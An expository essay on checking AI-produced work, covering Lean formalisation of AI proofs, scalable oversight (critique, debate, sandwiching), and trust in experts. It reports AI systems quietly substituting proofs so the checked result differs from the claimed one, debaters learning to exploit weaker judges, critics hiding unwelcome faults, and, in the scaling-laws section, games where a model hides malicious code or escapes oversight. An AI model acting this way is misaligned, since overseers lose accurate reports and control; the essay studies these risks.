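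OpenAI had experts to consult but still misjudged one of its own proofs. It first thought that six of its ten proofs were probably correct. Within a week it had changed its mind about problem 2, and *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) named five that it still trusted. By early August its practice had changed, and *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presents ten new results, each with a Lean proof written by the model that found it.

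Only some of the results in the much larger release of 6 October had Lean proofs. OpenAI published 722 manuscripts and withdrew three the next day. According to The Indian Express, one contained a sign error (a plus instead of a minus, or the reverse), and the other two relied on the construction that this error invalidated. Of the 719 main results that remained, 300, or about 42%, had Lean proofs, and readers have only the prose for the rest. Lean's kernel would reject a step with the wrong sign, so an attempt to formalise the faulty manuscript would probably have run into the error, though an AI system might then have fixed it without telling anyone.

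### Whether the theorem is the one people wanted

Lean cannot determine whether a formal statement means what people think it means. For example, there is no "smallest natural number that is not the sum of two natural numbers", because every n equals n + 0. But Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, point out that Lean's library function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 if the set is empty. In their example, Lean code gives this nonexistent number the value 0 and proves an equation about it. A checker who knew the mathematics but not this convention could easily miss the problem.

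Some mistakes in a formal statement get noticed because they make it impossible to prove. Lean's natural numbers include zero, so a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that didn't exclude zero would be false, with 0³ + 1³ = 1³ as a counterexample. But a version that covered only n = 4 would be true and far easier to prove, and Lean would accept it. If an AI system keeps revising a theorem and its proof until Lean accepts them, the remaining mistakes will tend to be those that make the theorem too weak.

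Something like this may have happened on a large scale in the spring of 2026, when Meta claimed to have used AI to translate 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean. The translation contained 45,000 declarations that Lean had accepted. Meta counted 56% of the target statements in one book as done, but Bastounis and colleagues quote a Lean user who looked at that book and could not find a statement without a fatal error. Another user thought that the successes in algebraic geometry were exactly the results that Lean's main library already contained. These comments come from an online forum, not a systematic audit, but experts found the faults quickly once they read the statements.

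People can make this reading easier by keeping the statements apart from the proofs. On the blog *Updates*, gasstationmanager (2026), a self-described non-expert, recommends putting the theorem statements alone in a separate folder and using software to confirm that each finished proof proves exactly the matching statement in that folder. In Tau Ceti, a library of mathematics in Lean, people similarly decide what the library should contain and review every change to that plan, while AI systems write and review the code.

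A shop owner could in principle benefit from the same division. An engineer might prove that the website never returns a customer record to a visitor who has not logged in. That would rule out infinitely many attacks, which no set of tests could do. But if the engineer's formal description of the system left out the direct connection to the database, strangers could still read the records even though the theorem was true. The owner would need someone who knows databases to review that description, which would be far shorter than the whole program.

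### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million-dollar Millennium Prize for determining whether a smooth three-dimensional flow that obeys them can break down. On 8 September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that it can, accompanied by a Lean formalisation. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*, OpenAI executives said that about 10,000 AI agents had worked on it, at a cost of millions of dollars. Scientific American wrote that the Lean certificate "all but guarantees" that the proof is correct.

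Bastounis and colleagues show that when an AI translates a proof into Lean, Lean can accept the result even though the original proof is wrong. Their first example is a school-level claim that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The claim is true because p(x) = (x − 1)²(x + 1), and neither factor is negative there. They gave GPT-6 Astra a proof based on the wrong factorisation, (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where p is 1. They asked it to write this argument in Lean. The model instead returned a correct proof with the right factorisation, and Lean accepted it. Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted the translation might have concluded that the original argument was sound.

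They then compared OpenAI's paper with its Lean code. One step in the paper concerns a smooth function F that repeats in two directions, and the function N⁻¹F obtained by undoing a certain kind of differentiation. The paper bounds N⁻¹F and its derivatives up to order m by the size of F and its derivatives up to order m + 4. The closest theorem in the Lean code is weaker because it needs derivatives of F up to order m + 5 for the same conclusion.

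The difference comes from how the two arguments add up waves. F is a sum of waves with different frequencies. If the first m + 4 derivatives of F are bounded, a wave of frequency k shrinks at least as fast as 1/kᵐ⁺⁴ as k grows. Undoing N can enlarge the wave by a factor of about k, and differentiating m times can enlarge it by another kᵐ, which leaves 1/k³. In two dimensions, the number of waves with frequency near k is roughly proportional to k, so together they contribute about 1/k². These contributions have a finite sum, which gives the bound. The Lean proof uses one more derivative, so its waves shrink like 1/k⁴, which is faster than the argument needs.

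So the paper's count of derivatives seems to work, as long as undoing N enlarges the waves no more than the paper claims. The mismatch shows only that Lean has not checked this step as written in the paper. Bastounis and colleagues say they make no claim about whether the written proof is correct. Their second example is a bound on the effect of pressure far from the centre of the flow. The paper and the Lean code give different bounds and prove them by different methods.

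This matters little to someone who only wants to know whether fluids can break down in this way. Hansen himself thinks the Lean code does solve the Navier–Stokes problem, as Hindustan Times reports, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. But a mathematician who used the paper's stronger bound in other work would be relying on a step that no computer has checked.

### A theorem about ambiguity

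Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no AI system can translate every mathematical text faithfully. Their example generalises the earlier case of a number that does not exist. Suppose a textbook defines a number as the smallest n for which a particular polynomial equation, containing n and at least nine other unknowns, has no solution in natural numbers. A faithful translator must find out whether this number exists before translating anything that depends on it. No procedure can do this correctly for every such equation.

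This would be true even if we had a device that solved the halting problem, which Turing proved no procedure can solve. For any given n, we could use the device to find out whether a search for a solution would ever end, and so whether a solution exists. We could then try n = 0, 1, 2 and so on until we found one with no solution. But if every n has a solution, we would go on forever without learning that no such n exists. Bastounis and colleagues build harder versions that even much more powerful devices could not solve, which is what they mean when they informally call faithful translation "harder than any computational problem".

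The theorem concerns a translator that must answer correctly for every possible text. It does not show how often such definitions occur in real papers. A translator that may decline doubtful cases can avoid the problem by requiring a proof that the number exists before using it. It would then reject some meaningful texts, just as a customer who refuses every program unless she can see that it will stop would reject some that do stop. Human referees cannot decide every such case either, and mathematics has progressed despite that limit.

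The theorem also does not explain the mismatches in the Navier–Stokes proof. Whether a bound needs four extra derivatives or five is a decidable question, and a careful translator could have kept the four. Bastounis and colleagues offer a simpler explanation for such mismatches: developers who count any proof that Lean accepts as a success give the AI system no reason to preserve the original argument.

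### Five physicists and a million lines of Lean

Physicists use the equations of Yang–Mills theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces. Another of the Millennium Prize Problems is to prove that the theory exists, in the sense that it can be constructed rigorously, and that it has a "mass gap", which means roughly that it predicts no massless particles. According to OpenAI's announcement, as quoted in the blog post *Secret Unified Physics Slop*, its model produced a prose proof of existence on 9 September. The company postponed the release until it had finished a Lean formalisation on 16 October, because the work was long and complex.

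The committee of five physicists had a formal proof to work with. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) wrote on 3 November that they were checking whether the formal proof's definitions and problem statement matched the standard ones, and whether it agreed with the informal text. A week later they said they were satisfied and published about a million lines of Lean. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that they did "not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page prose proof.

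The physicists thus accepted a result whose proof was beyond their understanding about two weeks after OpenAI announced it. Lean had checked the proof, so they only had to judge the theorem's statement. This still took considerable expertise. In a statement of 25 November, Douglas and colleagues wrote that OpenAI's formal theorem was at first "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory it constructed was Yang–Mills theory. They had to devise stronger tests, which the submission passed. They also found that OpenAI had not properly credited earlier work, which no Lean check would reveal.

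Other experts are not satisfied with the theorem. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, another post on the same blog, argues that OpenAI proved only "weak existence", which the official problem description accepts only if the solver also proves properties of the result. The sequence 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on illustrates the worry. It does not settle on any value, but picking every second number gives a sequence that does, with a limit of 0 or 1 depending on where one starts. Similarly, a sequence of approximations to Yang–Mills theory may have a limit even if nobody knows much about that limit.

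The critic has a point about the wording of the problem. But Arthur Jaffe, who wrote the problem description with Edward Witten, sits on the committee, and Witten told Mint that the proof is a "very important milestone". Running Lean again cannot resolve this disagreement, because the dispute is about what should count as existence. *Formalization of QFT?*, a post from March on the same blog, had already pointed out that physicists have no accepted definition of a quantum field theory, the kind of theory Yang–Mills is. A layperson who wants to know whether OpenAI has solved half of the problem has to choose which experts to believe.

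In the announcement, OpenAI also went beyond the theorem and claimed a "unified completion of the Standard Model", the main theory of particle physics. *The Shepherds Release the Flock* objects that the construction has no Higgs field, which the Standard Model needs to give particles their masses. On 25 November, after criticism of the secrecy, the committee released the 1,147 pages and everything else it held, and marked each item as unassessed.

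### Proofs that nobody understands

Many mathematicians think that even a correct proof of the right theorem can lack much of what they wanted. In a lecture at Caltech on 9 October, Terence Tao said that solving problems is only a means to broader ends. He compared open problems to lighthouses, which help people explore a landscape. People learn from failed attempts and partial progress, and if AI systems reach the solutions first, that exploration may never happen. He warned that further blind optimisation of problem-solving alone is "actively harmful to the long-term health of mathematics".

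More than two dozen winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, had made a similar complaint in an open letter in September. They described solving problems as a proxy for the real goal of conceptual understanding. For example, mathematicians would like to know whether the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, is true. But as Bastounis and colleagues note, they also hope that a proof will contain techniques they can use elsewhere. Millions of lines of Lean that nobody reads would settle whether the hypothesis is true, but might contribute very little to finding those techniques.

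Understanding may come later, however. In May, OpenAI published an AI-written disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points, and by August the company could list five papers by other mathematicians that built on it. Within hours of the Yang–Mills code's release, other groups were using AI agents to write explanations of it. It is too early to know whether such explanations will give people the same kind of insight as finding the proof themselves.

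A proof that nobody understands is enough for someone who only wants to know whether a theorem is true, but not for a mathematician who also hoped for insight, even if she never asked for it. She can at least notice what is missing by trying to use the proof's method on a new problem. The shop owner never wanted to understand her database, so she would gladly accept a million lines of proof that strangers cannot read the data, if someone she trusted had checked the proof's definitions of "strangers" and "read".

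## Checking with the help of other AI systems

The shop owner cannot judge whether a formal proof describes her database correctly, but she could ask a second AI system to look for ways to break into it. It might report that anyone who opens a certain web address without logging in will see her customer list. She can check this in a minute by opening the address in a private browser window.

This division of labour is the basic idea of *scalable oversight*, research on supervising AI systems whose work people cannot reliably judge unaided. AI systems search for faults or arguments, and the person judges only small claims within her competence. In the talk *Scalable Oversight*, Sophie Bridgers of Google DeepMind describes the goal as human supervision that improves along with the models' abilities. If such methods work well enough, premise 5 of the objection is false, because with their help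 the principal's approval would again depend on whether she got what she asked for.

### Critiques and witnesses of error

The simplest method is *critique*, in which an AI system lists possible faults in a piece of work and a person decides which of them are real. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Jan Leike describes an early experiment in which people looked for flaws in summaries of texts. They found more when they could read a model's critiques, whether a person or an AI system had written the summary, although the effect was modest.

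A critique is most useful if it includes a *witness of error*, a small piece of evidence that proves a fault and that someone can check without understanding the whole work. The web address is one example, and a charge of 20 followed by a refund of 20 is another, if the billing program then reports a debt. "The access policy on the customer table is too permissive" may be just as true, but the shop owner cannot check it and would have to take the critic's word for it. A critic working for a layperson therefore has to turn its findings into something she can try herself.

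*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) stresses that this kind of checking gives a one-sided guarantee. A witness that holds up shows that the work is faulty, but if nobody produces one, the work has only survived an attempt to refute it and may still be wrong.

When the critic reports no fault, this is stronger evidence that the work is sound if the critic finds a larger share of the faults that exist. Suppose 60 of 100 databases are insecure, and the critic finds a working way into 42 of those 60. Of the 58 databases it doesn't report, 18, or 31%, are insecure. If it had found a way into only six, 54 of the other 94, or 57%, would be insecure, which is almost the same as the 60% among all the databases.

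### Eight models that look for each other's mistakes

Marro and colleagues built a test on this principle to compare AI models on mathematics too hard for people to set and mark in the usual way. Eight models each wrote one question and its answer in each of 44 fields of mathematics. The other seven then looked for faults in each question and answer, and a single confirmed fault was enough to remove the question.

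The other models also answered the question. The question's author had to accept each answer or name a specific fault in it, and the model that gave the answer could defend it for up to five turns. The models not involved in the dispute then voted on whether the fault was real. If they disagreed, a person decided.

These human adjudicators had a master's degree or doctorate in mathematics or computer science. They could use any tool, including language models, and could skip questions outside their competence. They only had to decide whether an alleged fault was real, and never had to certify a whole answer. The adjudication took about 90 hours in total for a test with 352 questions and 2,464 answers.

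A critic could also object that an answer left out so much that nobody could check it with reasonable effort. If the adjudicators agreed, the answer lost. The mathematician who said that, as a journal editor, they would have rejected OpenAI's unintelligible paper was applying much the same rule. The rule stops a model from winning with an answer that is impossible to follow, though it also penalises correct answers that are badly explained.

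The final ranking of the models agreed well with their results in three mathematics competitions (correlations of 0.82 to 0.85). The ranking hardly changed when the researchers replaced the human adjudicators with GPT-3.5, the weakest of the eight models. This suggests a checker can settle disputes about work it could not have done itself.

But the eight models ranged from GPT-3.5, released in 2022, to the best of late 2025, so an adjudicator could get many individual disputes wrong and still rank them correctly. A further analysis, which treated the verdicts of the stronger GPT-5.4 as correct, is more informative. The models' critiques agreed with those verdicts in 88% to 96% of cases, while their share of correct answers ranged from 16% to 99%. So even models that rarely solved the problems were usually right about the faults in other models' solutions, assuming GPT-5.4's verdicts were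 correct.

Some wrong answers survived. In 4.2% of the pairs of surviving answers to the same question, the answers contradicted each other, so at least one was wrong. Among the strongest models, this happened in at most 0.4% of pairs. That low rate is reassuring, but comparing answers doesn't reveal mistakes that both models make.

### Work without short witnesses

Mathematics suits this method because one counterexample can refute a long argument. Marro and colleagues acknowledge that many other subjects lack such short refutations, and they warn against extending the method too readily to ethics, creative writing or policy analysis.

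Some claims that something exists are also hard to refute. If an AI system tells the shop owner that some supplier in Europe would sell scarves to her for under four pounds each, a critic could prove the claim wrong only by asking every supplier. She can solve this problem by asking the AI system for the supplier's name.

The number of scarves to order for December is harder to check. A critic might find a mistake in the sums or notice that the forecast ignores the three weeks when the shop was closed for repairs, and she can check both claims. But no fact available in October proves that an order of 400 is wrong, so the critic can show that the reasoning behind the order is flawed but not that the order is too large or too small.

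Critics may be especially helpful with omissions, because they are hard to notice. If a critic points out that a shop's database has no backups, the owner can check just by asking for yesterday's copy.

### Dividing a question among partial experts

Some work spans so many fields that no single person could judge it, even with a good critic. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) proposes asking specialists only which answers they can rule out.

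Suppose an AI system chooses between four diagnoses, each from a different branch of medicine. For each patient, someone picks one branch at random and asks a specialist in that branch whether the illness belongs to it. A cardiologist who answers no may not know what the patient has, but she has ruled out one of the four options.

A competent specialist will not rule out a correct diagnosis. If the system's diagnosis is one of the three wrong options, a specialist who rules out one of those three at random will rule it out a third of the time. The system's error rate is therefore three times the share of its diagnoses that specialists rule out. If they rule out 10%, the system is wrong about 30% of the time. In general, if there are K options and a share q of the system's answers are not ruled out, its accuracy is 1 − (K − 1)(1 − q).

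Each "no" carries less information than a full diagnosis, so an equally precise estimate requires 1 + (K − 2)/A times as many cases, where K is the number of options and A is the system's accuracy. That is almost four times as many with four options and 70% accuracy, and 71 times as many with 16 options and 20% accuracy. When Yin and colleagues tried the method on Japanese financial reports from 16 industries, the estimates based only on ruled-out options were very erratic. With fewer options and more data, the estimates came close to the accuracy measured with full answers.

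No specialists took part in these tests. The researchers generated the "no" answers from answer keys, so their simulated cardiologist never made a mistake. The method also does little to check a particular patient's diagnosis, because it grades a system over many cases. If the system diagnoses a kidney disease and a cardiologist rules out heart disease, the patient still doesn't know whether the diagnosis is right.

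Yin and colleagues suggest that engineers could similarly rule out their own part of a product as the source of a bug. This should work for many bugs, but a security hole can arise from two parts that are each fine on their own.

### Testing help that is meant for work nobody can judge

When nobody can judge a piece of work, it is difficult to test whether AI helps people judge it better. *Sandwiching*, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021, avoids this problem by using work that experts can judge. Researchers give the work to non-experts with AI help and compare the non-experts' verdicts with the experts'. The name refers to the model, which knows more than the non-experts but less than the experts. In an early trial in 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues found that people who could chat with an unreliable AI model answered questions better than the model alone or people without its help.

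GPQA, a 2023 set of graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, shows how large the difference between experts and non-experts can be. Experts in the relevant field answered about 65% of the questions correctly. Skilled people from other fields got 34% right, even though they could search the web and spent more than half an hour per question on average. Guessing would give 25%. AI models have since overtaken these non-experts. Yin and colleagues found that GPT-5 nano, a small model from 2025, got about 60% right.

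Leike points out that sandwiching works only while there are experts whom the researchers can trust. He prefers to take a real piece of AI work, plant a fault in it and show people either the original or the faulty version. The researchers know where the fault is, even if no expert could have found it, so they can measure whether people find it more often with an AI assistant's help. But the assistant may detect signs that someone altered the work rather than the fault itself. It would then look more helpful in the experiment than it would be in practice.

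### Showing evidence or showing a verdict

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) used sandwiching to find out what kind of help works best. People without training in fact-checking judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. An AI fact-checker searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict with a confidence score.

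On all 1,918 sentences, the AI fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time and individual people 75.1% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it was right 60.5% of the time, while the majority vote of several people was right 71.3% of the time. Using the AI's verdict where it was confident and the majority vote elsewhere was right 89.3% of the time.

The researchers then gave people different parts of the AI's report on the difficult sentences. Most versions made no significant difference to overall accuracy. People who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts did very well when it was right, with about 85% accuracy, but significantly worse than people without help when it was wrong. On these sentences, the harm from this *over-reliance* roughly cancelled out the benefit people got when the AI was right.

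The one version that clearly helped showed only the search results and the selected quotations.

| | People without help | People who saw only the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI's verdict was right | 71.3% | 79.3% |
| Correct when the AI's verdict was wrong | 61.5% | 64.0% |

With majority votes from people who saw the evidence, the combined system reached 91.3% accuracy. It made 8.7 errors per 100 sentences, compared with 12.3 for the AI alone, so human judgement helped even though the AI was better at the task overall. But Jain and colleagues note that people working with CriticGPT, an earlier model for finding faults in AI work, did better than people alone but no better than the model alone.

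With practice, the same pool of people raised their unaided accuracy to 82.7%. Showing them evidence then no longer helped, and the full report with verdicts and confidence scores made them less accurate. A developer who chooses a form of help based on one experiment would therefore have to keep testing it.

People also have to be able to use the evidence. Anyone who can read can compare a sentence with a quotation from a website. If the shop owner's assistant showed her the relevant lines of her database's access rules without a verdict, she could not rely too much on its judgment, but she would learn nothing from them.

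### Debate

An AI system that argues for only one side may leave out anything that counts against that side. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed *debate*, in which two equally capable AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person judges which is right. They hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than refuting a lie. An honest debater needs to expose only one false step, so successive exchanges can narrow a large disagreement to a point that the judge can settle.

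*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) explains that experiments with debate have given mixed results. Debate worked better than a single adviser when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see. When everyone had the same information, judges did not consistently do better with a debate than by answering directly. Jain and colleagues also showed fact-checkers two AI reports that argued for opposite verdicts, and found that the reports neither helped nor misled them.

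The objection to narrow targets is about a lack of skill, whereas hiding a text creates a lack of access. An experiment by Carro and colleagues comes closer to testing a lack of skill. They asked 507 people, divided among five conditions, about scientific and technological subjects that most of them did not know well. One question was whether American policy in the 1970s had restricted an existing market for supersonic flight or only supported exploratory research. The researchers arranged for about half of the participants to start with a false belief about the general subject, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for opposing answers in three short turns each.

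Participants' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate on their question. In another group, participants could question a single AI adviser that argued for one answer, and their accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The adviser defended the false answer about half the time, so people who always believed it would have scored about 50%.

Debate therefore seems to help people who know little about a subject, but 57.6% is still a poor score when guessing would give 50%. The debate group also started ten points below the adviser group, which left it more room to improve. A principal could get better accuracy by relying only on confident judgements. Among people who had read a debate on their own question, judgements made with a confidence of 85 or more out of 100 were right 75% of the time, though these were only about a quarter of the total. Combining several people's votes, weighted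 by confidence, gave an accuracy of 65.3%. Letting them discuss the debate with each other brought no further improvement.

Training AI systems through debate would require far more verdicts than people could give, so developers would probably want AI judges. Carro and colleagues found that reading debates did not reliably help AI judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, but the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. They also report that when Wells and colleagues trained debaters with a weaker AI model as the judge, the debaters became more accurate in mathematics but also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Kenton and colleagues, however, found that training with debate reduced this kind of exploitation compared with ordinary training on AI feedback.

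### Arguments too long to refute

A dishonest debater can also split a false claim into so many parts that nobody can find the false one. Suppose it claims that a 2,000-digit number is prime, when the number is the product of two 1,000-digit primes. It divides all the possible smaller factors into ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. Exactly one of these claims is false. To point to it, the opponent would have to find where the factor lies, which is practically impossible.

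In this example the opponent can still show that the argument is wrong, because quick tests can show that a number is not prime without finding its factors. Other subjects may have no such shortcut. The opponent may then have good reason to think that the argument is wrong somewhere, but it can only tell the judge so, and a dishonest opponent could say the same about a sound argument. Researchers call this the problem of *obfuscated arguments*. It is especially awkward because the dishonest debater does not need to know which part is false either.

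*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposes a reply. One debater, the prover, still splits the claim into parts, but the other, the estimator, only has to say how probable each part is. If one of 1,000 parts is false and nobody can tell which, the estimator can give each part a probability of 99.9%. Each part then looks almost certain, but the estimates together imply that one part is expected to be false, so the argument does not establish its conclusion. The prover could object that the estimate for a particular part is too low, but it could not support the objection because it can't tell which part is false.

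This is a theoretical result about idealised debaters, and it assumes, roughly, that an argument's conclusion does not depend on tiny differences in the probabilities. A cruder defence is to reject any argument that nobody can check in the time available, as the adjudicators could do in the test by Marro and colleagues.

### Whether the helper can be trusted

If an AI system checks the shop owner's database and gives her a witness of error, nobody has to check that system. She can open the web address and see whether it shows the customer list, even if the system that found it is unreliable or dishonest. False alarms still take up her time, and a critic could raise more of them than she can check. Marro and colleagues guarded against this by letting adjudicators reject a critique that listed too many faults, though none of their models tried to overwhelm the adjudicators this way.

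When the critic reports no faults, people have to decide whether to trust it. It may have missed a fault, or its training may have discouraged it from mentioning one. For example, if developers reward a critic whenever people accept its criticisms, it may learn to report only faults that people readily recognise. Planting faults in databases and counting how many the critic finds would give some idea of how far to trust it when it reports none, but only for the kinds of fault that someone thought of planting.

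Leike's own plan is to build trust in stages. People first train an assistant on tasks that they can judge themselves. They then use its help to judge somewhat harder tasks, train a better assistant on those, and repeat the process. He admits that it would be difficult to know which stage a task belongs to. A model might detect before its supervisors do that a task is too hard for them to judge, and then act without effective supervision.

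### Errors that models share

A second AI system adds little if it has the same blind spots as the first. Suppose an AI system builds an insecure database 10% of the time and a checker misses 10% of insecure databases. If their mistakes are unrelated, 1% of all databases are insecure and pass the check. But if half of the insecure databases come from a gap in knowledge that both systems share, the checker misses all of that half and a tenth of the rest. Then 5.5% of all databases are insecure and pass.

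In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) measured how well a second model can detect a first model's mistakes. They calculated how improbable each word of the first model's answer was according to the second model. In their example, the first model states confidently that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942. The second model gives "1942" a low probability, which is a sign that the date may be wrong.

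The score for such a signal is the chance that it ranks a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one. A useless signal scores 50%. On a general knowledge test, the second model's surprise scored 73% on average, while the first model's own uncertainty scored 59%. Pairs of similar-sized models from different developers did as well on this test as pairs with a large difference in ability, probably because the similar-sized models had learned to make different mistakes.

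The signal failed where the models had similar gaps in knowledge. For one pair with almost the same accuracy on a trivia test, it scored 42%, which means it rated right answers as more suspect than wrong ones. All of the models were small, with at most eight billion parameters, and the answers were short. The results therefore show that shared errors can make this kind of check fail, but not how often that would happen with the best models of 2026 or when checking a whole database.

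Carro and colleagues found a similar pattern in groups of AI judges who read a debate and then discussed it. In groups of seven judges drawn from five models, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. In groups of seven copies of one model, accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1%, and judges in the minority gave up their answer more often when they were right than when they were wrong. A shop owner who wants a second AI system to check the first should therefore choose one from a different developer, and should not put too much weight on agreement between copies of the same model.

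### Supervision across a wider gap

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied what happens as the supervised system becomes more capable than its supervisor. They had language models play four games in which a "guard" tries to stop a "Houdini" from evading oversight. In one, Houdini hid a malicious function in a program and the guard had to spot it. The others were a debate, the party game Mafia and a simulated escape from an AI company.

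They compared success in these games with the models' general ability, using a rating system from chess in which a player with a 400-point lead should win about ten games for each one it loses. When Houdini had a 400-point lead in general ability, they estimated that supervision would succeed only about one time in ten in three of the games. In the debate it would succeed about half the time, which is no better than a judge would do by guessing. Success rates generally fell further as the gap widened.

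These estimates already allow for supervision in stages, in which a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then supervises a stronger one still. This can work much better than having the trusted model supervise the strongest one directly, but every step has to succeed. If each of three steps succeeds 80% of the time, the whole process succeeds only 51% of the time.

The games differed in which side gained more from greater ability. In debate, more capable judges made better decisions, but more capable debaters were no better at fooling them. In the game where an attacker hid malicious functions in code, ability helped the attacker more, mainly because stronger models were better at writing malicious functions that worked, not at hiding them. Engels and colleagues conclude that developers should look for forms of supervision in which extra ability helps the supervisor more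 than the system being supervised.

The exact success rates deserve little weight. The models date from 2025 or earlier, the researchers had instructed them to misbehave, and the estimates assume that trends continue in a straight line. The guards were also all language models, and even the weakest could read the program it was inspecting, which the shop owner cannot do.

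## Trusting work one cannot check

The shop owner cannot judge the work of her dentist, car mechanic or solicitor either, yet she gets by. This suggests another reply to premise 5. People have always depended on experts they could not check, so perhaps she can trust an AI system in the same way, without a test, a proof or a second system. That depends on what makes it reasonable to trust human experts.

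### Good reasons to defer

In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig argues that a person can have good reasons to believe something without having any evidence for it, as long as she has good reasons to believe that someone else has the evidence. A patient who has never read a study of laetrile, a supposed cancer cure, can rationally take a cancer researcher's word that it does not work. The chain of trust can be longer, as when her family doctor recommends a cardiologist, but it has to end with someone who has examined the evidence.

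Scientists depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig's example is a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent about 50 person-years collecting the data, five groups analysed it, and many of the authors would not have known how a given number in the paper was calculated. Much of modern science would not count as knowledge if trust of this kind could not produce it.

He concludes that it is sometimes irrational for laypeople to think for themselves. A layperson can raise objections, but only experts can judge whether those objections are good. She may still refuse to defer if she has reason to think an expert is biased, lying or covering for colleagues.

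Hardwig admits that laypeople can't easily tell who the experts are, since asking the right questions exposes only the more obvious quacks, but he argues that even a lesser expert's opinion is better than the layperson's own. This is usually true, but the shop owner could also keep her records on paper instead of trusting either the AI system or herself. To decide whether to do that, she needs to know how likely the database is to leak.

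Hardwig's argument also requires that the expert did the work behind the opinion. When an AI agent reports that it has checked a database for security holes, its user needs some reason to think it ran the checks.

### Five kinds of evidence for a novice

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice could rationally trust one expert over another who disagrees. Suppose one security engineer tells the shop owner her database is safe and another tells her it is not. Goldman considers five kinds of evidence she might use: the engineers' arguments, credentials, interests and track records, and the opinions of other experts.

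The engineers' arguments are of limited help to her, because she usually cannot tell whether the premises are true or how well they support the conclusion. She may notice that one engineer answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered. Goldman counts this as some evidence that the first has greater expertise, but warns that a quick and polished speaker may just have been coached well. This evidence is probably even weaker with language models, which can produce a fluent answer to almost any objection.

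If other engineers agree that the database is safe, the value of their agreement depends on how they reached it. Suppose half of all databases are secure, and an engineer calls 90% of the secure ones safe but also 30% of the insecure ones. If she calls a database safe, the chance that it is secure rises from 50% to 75%. If a second engineer with the same error rates examines it independently and agrees, the chance rises to 90%. But if he only repeats what she said, the chance stays at 75%, and ten more people like him would not change it. Goldman shows that his agreement still adds nothing if he agrees with her only 80% of the time, as long as he is equally likely to agree whether she is right or wrong.

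Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement, since the people who award a degree or licence certify that the candidate has mastered what they consider sound. A credential is therefore only as reliable as their judgement.

An expert's interests are often easier for a novice to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of reports sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Some of this difference could arise because companies fund studies of drugs that already look promising. Outsiders find it much harder to notice a bias that a whole profession shares.

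Goldman thinks that track records may be the novice's best evidence. To use them, she has to know which of the expert's past answers were right, and he argues that she can sometimes learn this because many questions become easier to answer with time. Only an astronomer can predict an eclipse over Santa Fe in 2130, but on the day anyone there will be able to see whether it happens. Similarly, a car owner can see that a mechanic's repair worked without understanding it. Once the novice has identified a few real experts this way, she can extend some trust to the people they train or recommend.

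Such records are often unavailable, for instance to a juror hearing two expert witnesses disagree. Goldman describes his conclusion as "a cause for neither elation nor gloom". *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic about whether novices can reliably reach a better-justified judgement when experts disagree.

### Oil or a new engine

Goldman's novice wants to know which expert is right. A customer also has to worry that an expert who knows what she needs will sell her something else. She can inspect a coat before buying it and judge a cheese when she eats it, but with some purchases she never finds out whether she got what she needed. Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced the term "credence goods" for these in 1973, with repairs as a typical example.

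Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006) built a simple model of markets where the seller knows more than the buyer about what the buyer needs, in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*. In the model, a car has stopped, and only the mechanic can tell whether it needs oil or a new engine.

| | The car needs oil | The car needs a new engine |
|---|---|---|
| **The mechanic adds oil** | The car runs | The car does not run (under-treatment) |
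| **The mechanic replaces the engine** | The car runs, but the customer paid for work she did not need (over-treatment) | The car runs |

The mechanic can also add oil and bill for an engine, which is overcharging. The customer is satisfied in three of the four cases in the table, and she can discover only under-treatment by herself. The shop owner is worse off than the customer because an insecure database runs just as well as a secure one, so even under-treatment would satisfy her.

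Dulleck and Kerschbamer show that two conditions can limit these problems. Under *liability*, the mechanic cannot just add oil when the car needs a new engine. Under *verifiability*, she cannot bill for an engine she did not install. In the simplest version of the model, where all customers are alike and stay with the mechanic who examined their car, either condition alone makes honesty pay if the prices are right.

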